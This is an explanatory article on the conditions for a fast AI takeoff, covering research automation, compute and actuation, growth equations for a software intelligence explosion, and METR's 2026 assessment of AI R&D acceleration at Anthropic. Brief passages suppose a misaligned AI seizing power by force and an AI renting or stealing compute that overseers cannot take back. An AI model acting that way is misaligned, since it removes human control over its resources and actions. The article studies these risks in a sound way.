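# Autonomous research, computing power and the means to act in the world as conditions for a fast AI takeoff

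## What are the three conditions, and what would count as a fast takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond human ability. Nobody has observed one, and forecasters disagree about how long it would last and what it would require. If AI systems matched the best human AI researchers tomorrow, three conditions are often proposed for them to become far superhuman within months. The first is autonomous research ability, which means carrying AI research from a question to a tested result without human researchers. The second is computing power, or compute. The third is actuation, which means causing change outside the model's own computation, through markets, connected computer systems, machines or human workers who follow instructions. Whether a fast takeoff needs all three at once depends a good deal on what has to take off and how quickly.

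### What counts as fast

In a fast takeoff, progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens in months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this threshold to define an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a shorter one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People who expect the same six-month transition may therefore call it fast or moderate, depending on which definition they use.

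Both of those thresholds concern what AI can do, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed one based on world output. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, turns this into a ratio between each doubling time and the next, and calls four or more fast and two or less slow. In the historical series that Davidson tabulates, which starts around 5000 BC, no ratio exceeds 2.7, even across the Industrial Revolution, so a fast takeoff by this measure would be a more abrupt change of pace than industrialisation was. There may have been a ratio above four around the beginning of agriculture.

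These yardsticks measure different events. A capability takeoff is rapid growth in what AI systems can do, whether or not the outside world has changed yet. An economic takeoff is rapid growth in physical output and in the technology people use. Davidson makes nearly the same distinction between "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", but impact also includes effects such as military power. Sandberg had already distinguished the takeoff of one entity or small group from a change in the whole economy in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

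For an example of the first without the second, imagine a company whose AI systems match its own researchers in March and by September surpass every human expert at any work a person can do on a screen. In September the world still has about as many cranes, power stations and hospital beds as it had in March. There may be many designs for better ones, but somebody has to build them. In Davidson's growth model, if the stock of physical capital and the level of technology stay fixed while cognitive labour grows without limit, output rises only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

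AI's impact can also arrive faster than its abilities did. Davidson describes a case in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force. Economic output is therefore a late signal, since dangerous capabilities may exist long before growth statistics change, and the balance of power can shift in the meantime.

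### The conditions and their degrees

Each condition is a matter of degree. In research, the range runs from AI that helps with a few tasks to AI that chooses the question, designs and runs the experiment, judges the result and decides what to try next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to this whole range, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work. AI's place in this range matters a great deal, because feedback becomes strong only when a product does a large share of the work that goes into the next product. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves the company 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast, an effect far too small to notice.

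Compute has several uses, which compete for the same chips. Research compute runs experiments, training compute produces new models, and inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. Total compute may grow during a takeoff or stay fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because developers can put improved software back into research almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

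Who controls the chips also matters. A company can give its AI a large compute budget and later withdraw it, but computing power that an AI rents or steals for itself is harder for anyone to take back. This difference may have little effect on the pace of research, but it greatly affects the balance of power.

Even purely digital research needs a little actuation, because an AI that starts an experiment on its developer's servers is already acting on a connected computer system. Higher levels of actuation include trading, placing orders, operating other people's software and telling a technician what to mix in which flask. At the highest level, AI runs factories whose machines build more machines with little human labour, which could lead to accelerating physical growth, known as an industrial explosion. A single job can involve both cognitive work and actuation. Davidson counts a plumber's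 second-by-second perception of the problem and choice of what to do as cognitive tasks, whereas turning the wrench is actuation.

### Four claims about a condition

The sentence "a fast takeoff needs compute" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about takeoff often switch between them. It can mean that compute is necessary, so a fast takeoff can't happen without enough of it. It can mean that compute is sufficient, so enough of it would cause a fast takeoff by itself. A more modest claim is that compute sets the speed, so a developer with half the chips would get to the same place later. Or it can mean that compute limits how far the process goes, so a takeoff could begin on existing chips and level off once software can't get any more out of them.

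Whether AI progress could accelerate and how quickly it could do so are separate claims that need separate evidence. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take three months or more, which is direct evidence about speed but little evidence about whether progress could accelerate at all. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection to Bostrom from the writer Kevin Kelly that also concerns speed, which is that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes. If those processes take weeks, a takeoff in days is impossible, but a takeoff in a year may still be possible.

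Conditions can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone. Sandberg describes a growth model in which innovation depends on existing technology and on capital, meaning equipment and other productive assets. Doubling only one of them may less than double the rate of innovation, but doubling both more than doubles it, which is enough for explosive growth even with a constant population. A forecaster who tested each separately and found it too weak would wrongly rule out explosive growth.

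### Feedback and diminishing returns

The growth in such models comes from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and more research makes better AI. Diminishing returns slow this growth, because each further unit of effort yields less. Ord describes two sources of diminishing returns in research: people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, and new ideas get harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones. The loop accelerates if each improvement in AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. If it adds effort more slowly, the gains shrink from one round to the next. Economists express this balance in a single equation.

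A loop that keeps running can still run at very different speeds. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, say four years. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the doublings get shorter. If the first takes four years and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, and the calculated quantity is infinite at the end of the eighth year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

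Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach a singularity. Some limit would intervene first, and the curve would bend into an S, though the calculation can still describe most of the climb correctly. Ord also points out that many economic models leave out a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. If the first doubling takes four years and later ones take a half, a third, a quarter of that time and so on, the doublings keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without bound. Progress would be extremely rapid but would never reach a date at which the mathematics fails. A singularity requires the time for each round of the loop to shrink towards zero, which is demanding if each round includes a training run.

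### From Good's argument to Hanson's objection

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He names only one condition, the ability to design, and in effect treats it as sufficient. He leaves out how long each design takes, what the new machine runs on and who builds it.

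Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, modeled the timing in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His model starts when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and faster as the community of computer scientists grows. Spending on AI adds artificial members to that community, and their work makes computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. In the model, any steady rate of spending, however small, makes the community infinitely large at a finite date.

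In Solomonoff's model, the date at which the equations reach infinity depends partly on spending. If a year's budget, at starting prices, buys computing capacity equal to that of the whole human community, the date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, so spending affects the timing only weakly. The falling price of computing matters more. Solomonoff called its continued exponential fall the critical part of the equations, and took the infinity as a sign that they would break down before that point.

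The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result with a simpler model. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that faster computers produce knowledge faster. If only humans produce knowledge, computing power grows exponentially, as it had for decades. Once computers contribute as well, a singularity appears. Moravec thought the assumption that knowledge multiplies speed was too optimistic, but the model still produced a singularity when he weakened it. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) explains why. If growth depends on a power of existing knowledge, any power even slightly above one produces a singularity, though perhaps a distant one.

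In both models, researchers have ideas and computing gets cheaper, but neither model includes the factories that make the chips. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) lists Solomonoff and Moravec among those whose case for human-level AI rests on continued exponential improvement in hardware. The assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper thus left implicit a great deal of actuation, the physical work needed to produce that hardware. The assumption seemed safe at the time because human engineers kept making better hardware.

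Bostrom's 2014 account is looser and covers more. In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the effort going into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to that effort. Optimisation power should rise once AI reaches human level, because investors take notice, and rise again after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when most of the improvement comes from the system itself. Recalcitrance might be low because a project could buy much more hardware, and because a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the internet's content. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

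*Superintelligence 6* observes that the ratio is true by definition, so the argument depends on how its two parts behave. The argument is weakest for the period before crossover, because Bostrom gives little reason to expect either explosive growth then or an early crossover. Commenters on the guide added that developers would probably have used up the cheap hardware and available text on the way to human level. They were largely right about the text. Chan and colleagues report that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, and that the supply is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

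The economist Robin Hanson accepts that growth could be rapid, but thinks it would come from the whole economy. In Hanson's models, which Sandberg surveys, machine intelligence makes the economy double in months instead of years, and the shift to a machine-dominated economy could take only a few years. Hanson rejects the local version, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), in which a small team with one AI system starts from resources "tiny on a global scale" and races ahead after one big innovation. To overtake the world, that team would have to innovate faster than everybody else put together, while everybody else is also improving their tools and selling them to one another.

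Hanson debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they shared. Hanson treated self-improving AI as one more speed-up in growth, comparable to those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that grouping such different things together nearly assumes the conclusion. He argued that human science has always relied on a brain it could not redesign, whereas an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would have no such fixed part. He expected such an AI's progress to be either flat or explosive, depending on whether the feedback from self-improvement passed a threshold.

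The fast takeoff scenario no longer involves a small team. Chan and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This somewhat weakens Hanson's objection to a takeoff in capability, since the project would no longer start with next to nothing. His objection holds up better against a local economic takeoff, because a company does not acquire the world's mines and factories by improving its software. Neither debater in 2008 measured how much faster research goes when AI gets better, or how much harder the next improvement has become by then.

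## Could automated AI research speed itself up without new hardware?

If AI software improves fast enough relative to the effort it takes, research ability alone might produce a fast takeoff on existing chips. In such a software intelligence explosion, each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones, without new chips, power stations or robots. Researchers have tried to measure both the rate of software improvement and the effort it takes.

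### How many researchers could existing chips run?

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of researchers per developer on how many tokens, or fragments of words, a developer's models can generate in a day. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that equals one researcher's working day, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The right number of tokens per working day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million researchers.

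This estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research ability will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. It also assumes that the company uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for paying customers. The estimate only counts workers, and how much they would discover depends on how well they can divide up the work and how hard the remaining problems are.

The automated workforce would also grow without new chips, because better software keeps lowering the cost of running AI. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and a substantial part of that fall comes from software. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would grow the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States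 took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

### The equation for the loop

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the speed of progress. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort that goes into improving it:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, a constant research effort adds the same amount to A every year, so A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

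While humans do the research, E depends on how many people a company can hire. Full automation ties E to A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the rate falls and progress fades. The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, therefore has a threshold at 1.

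The ratio r can be estimated from history. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled over some period and software quality doubled 1.4 times, r was about 1.4. If r is above the threshold of 1 once software supplies the researchers, each doubling of the workforce produces more than one doubling of software quality, which in turn more than doubles the workforce.

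The step from A to E is straightforward if better software means AI that needs less computing power to run. It is less certain if better software means more capable AI, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be too cautious, since even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord makes the related point that versions of the model in which A measures only efficiency describe a growing workforce of constant ability. The explosion in these versions is in the supply of labour, and a project that could also make its researchers more intelligent would presumably do at least as well.

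### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take the two exponents from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates them from the history of three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training. The next doubling takes 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take

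4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software is about 500 times as good as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the doubling times kept shrinking at the same rate forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so the equation reaches infinity only about two months after the tenfold speed-up.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible intervals, each of which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one excludes values below 1. If β stays at 1.01, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last when r is 0.73, but less than half as long when r is 2.09. The historical data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown.

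The estimated λ of 1.40 is also odd. As Ord notes, the standard model takes λ to be at most 1, because parallel researchers duplicate effort. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Real teams may sometimes achieve this, but more likely the estimate includes progress that came from the growing number of chips researchers had during the same years.

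This matters even if r is right, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. The speed of that acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r is still 1.39 but λ is 0.6, then β is 0.43, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up comes after about 37 months instead of 17. Reaching it takes 20 doublings, so the software has to become about a million times better, and it may reach some limit first.

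Even with all the parameters known, the date would be uncertain if progress came in large steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts Chan and colleagues' exponents into a model in which improvements arrive at random times. When each improvement raises the quality of the software by 1%, the equation reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. When each one doubles the quality, the range widens to 10 to 32 months. Acceleration in such large steps is also hard to distinguish from steady growth. Even an observer who already knew the starting rate and the expected acceleration would need to see nine doublings to do so reliably, and on average less than two months would then remain before the equation reached infinity. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

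### From the equation to a forecast

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made the fullest early case that this loop would accelerate. They imagine AI that can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company, and assume the number of chips stays fixed once it arrives. They then compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at the same performance fell 18-fold, a doubling of efficiency about every 15 months. Across several areas of machine learning and computer science, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. They think the two main obstacles, the fixed supply of chips for experiments and the months needed to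 train each new system, would slow progress but might not stop the acceleration, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden turn this case into a forecast. It starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. Davidson and Houlden expect a smaller speed-up in research itself, because the researchers get in one another's way and share the same chips for their experiments. In a simple version of their model, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 15.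 Five AI researchers surveyed put the speed-up of AI progress as a whole at between 2 and 20. Their average was 5, but it rose to 14 when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

What happens next depends on returns to research. Davidson and Houlden use a slightly different ratio from r because they count only the part of progress that comes from thinking, which they assume is half. The threshold is still 1. They start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

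| Reason for the adjustment | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve a model after its main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy gains that each larger scale of hardware offers | 1.7 |
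| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median is above the threshold of 1, but by much less than the size of the adjustments. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, the median would be below 1. That doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of human productivity.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate a limit on how much software can improve. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then guess that learning could be between 10^4 and 10^10 times as efficient as it is in humans, since the brain sees little data for its size and spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research. Together, these estimates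 leave room for a 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold improvement. That is far larger than the largest gain they could find on record, which was about 100-fold in three years for models at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

Running the model many times with different values gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, would happen within one year, and about 20% for more than ten years of progress. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress happening within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, to which Davidson and Houlden think chips and software contributed equally. With the chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. The forecast also assumes that nobody pauses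 to understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

With their median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and the pace starts to fall again once the software has covered about a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Chan and colleagues' calculation has no initial jump, because it starts from the doubling time that human researchers achieve today, so all its speed comes from acceleration. AI progress could become about ten times as fast in both analyses, but for different reasons.

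The jump also means that a fast takeoff does not require r to be above 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated further, each year would still bring a decade of progress. If r were below 1, progress would slow over time, but several years' worth could happen first.

### What the historical data leave out

All of these estimates draw on a period when the number of chips grew very quickly, which Chan and colleagues warn probably makes r look too high. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small ones when it uses little. Researchers may therefore credit software alone for gains that also required more compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that much of the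 measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of scale-dependent changes like the transformer. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting everyone who has published papers in a subfield. That count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and if the subfield is defined too broadly, it includes people who contributed nothing. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for the two. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would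 raise r.

The largest uncertainty is about experiments, which need chips as well as researchers. When Ho and Whitfill allow for this, effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) get sharply different answers from two versions of the same analysis.

### How long does each round take?

The loop equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea made the whole workforce better at once. Ord first asks what the equation would need for A to reach infinity at a finite date, even on those terms. If software improves at a speed f(A), then a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

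t* = ∫ dA/f(A).

When f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, such as the 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the sum is finite and there is a singularity. When f(A) is A itself, growth is exponential and the sum is infinite. When f(A) is A log A, growth is faster than exponential but the sum is still infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to log A. In the continuous equation this is a narrow case, and a little extra duplication of effort would be enough to rule it out.

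When improvement comes in rounds, A normally stays finite over any finite period. Suppose each new AI system takes three months to build. Only four rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year however large the steps were. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that A grow without bound as the rounds go on and that the time each round takes (the generation time) shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

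There is no singularity if the rounds get shorter too slowly, however much each round improves A. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/n to A.

Progress can still be very fast without a singularity. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, again with Chan and colleagues' exponents. With a delay of three months there is no singularity, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved 1,000-fold would reach a million-fold improvement 6.4 months later and a trillion-fold improvement 6.4 months after that. Growth would surely reach some ceiling. Ord's theorem is therefore only a weak argument against years of progress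 being compressed into months, though it is a strong one against infinite growth.

Ord thinks each round of AI improvement probably has a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model within seconds, but such short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would probably run out quickly. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

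The main training run sets an obvious minimum on the time needed to produce a new model. Davidson examines this limit in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With his median values and no retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of each training run to keep up. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the computation in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

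That result assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly and training runs still take about 100 days, the delay is much longer. In Davidson's simple simulation, retraining then increases the time until the equation reaches infinity from about 5 months to about 16. If training runs have already fallen to 30 days, retraining only about doubles that time. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand, or improvements that need no new training run turn out to be large. These include more efficient ways to run a model, better tools around it and further training of an existing model.

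Both of Davidson's calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter and that developers can split a run across many chips as finely as they like. Ord's minimum generation time contradicts the first assumption. The training run then limits how fast progress can eventually become, but it does not prevent a rapid rise before that point, so a takeoff within a year or two remains possible.

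### How many researchers can work at once?

Another problem with the loop equation is that it predicts an implausible jump in the pace of progress on the first day of automation. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million automated ones. With λ at 1.40, this 10,000-fold increase makes progress about 400,000 times as fast, so software that used to double every 4.5 months would double every 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from today's pace. They also warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth rates of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold for very large amounts of research labour.

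Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the usual equations overstate how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery, because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. The equations allow for some of this duplication, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose productivity could not double within ten minutes, however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to follow others.

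Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology that lets researchers work in parallel. It includes anything that helps divide up work and track and combine the results, such as a simulator in which engineers can test many changes at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, this technology caps the amount of research effort that is useful. The cap has usually mattered little because human researchers have been scarce, but it might matter a great deal with tens of millions of automated researchers.

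The outcome depends on how quickly the maximum rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, whether progress accelerates depends on r, as usual. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

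New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the existing copies know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large jump in useful team size when machines take over from people. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Some experiments also consist of calculations that must be done in order. More chips can run more of these experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one.

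Trammell does not estimate the maximum or how fast it rises, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This experiment would show the size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until somebody runs it, we can infer little about speed from the workforce estimate of 20 million.

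Better researchers would help even where adding more would not, because a system that chooses more promising experiments needs fewer of them. This gain doesn't depend on coordinating many researchers. Trammell accepts that automation could speed up research in this way too. The limit on parallel work therefore counts most heavily against models in which all the gains come from running more copies.

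### Data and the tasks that remain

The loop also needs training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that better software includes ways to get the same ability from less data, so the quantity of data need not grow. Improving the quality of the data is harder. Developers now use human writing, demonstrations by paid experts and exercises built from software that people have written. None of these contains examples of work beyond human level, so AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because models can already exceed human performance through trial and error where a computer can check the results. AI research suits this approach fairly well, since an automated researcher can change a training method, run it and measure whether the new model is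 better.

The calculations so far assume that AI does all of the research, but companies have not reached that point. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model in which AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. Suppose that AI does 90% of a project instantly and the remaining 10% takes people as long as before. The project then goes ten times as fast, and a more intelligent AI would not speed it up further until it could take over some of the remaining work.

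According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Davidson and three co-authors found that research could still accelerate explosively in such conditions if automation advanced quickly enough. In that analysis, AI could improve hardware as well as software, so it is weaker evidence about whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

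A tenfold speed-up would be enough for a fast takeoff if it lasted a year. If people still had to do 1% of the work, research could speed up at most a hundredfold. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, which are also likely to be the hardest to automate.

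## How much AI research can AI do by itself now?

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at one leading developer and led a growing share of its research. There was much less evidence that AI could invent important methods or choose good research questions without people. A company can speed up its research a great deal while its staff still do this work, but the staff then limit how much faster it can go.

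Assistance, such as writing the code for a researcher's experiment, is the easiest part of AI research to automate. Carrying out a whole project on a question set by people is harder. Choosing the question is harder still, because it requires judging which possible experiments should get limited chips and weeks of work.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A week later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal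 data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Roughly doubling the rate of improvement is a large change for a company to make in a year, but it is still far from a fast takeoff.

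The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the scores. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

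The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace of progress before and after. Including the newer internal models rules this out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The distinction between a jump and a faster pace matters because the Mythos models were larger than their predecessors, and a company can get a single jump by training a larger model even if its research goes no faster.

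According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

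Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who saw this material found much of it ambiguous. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust too.

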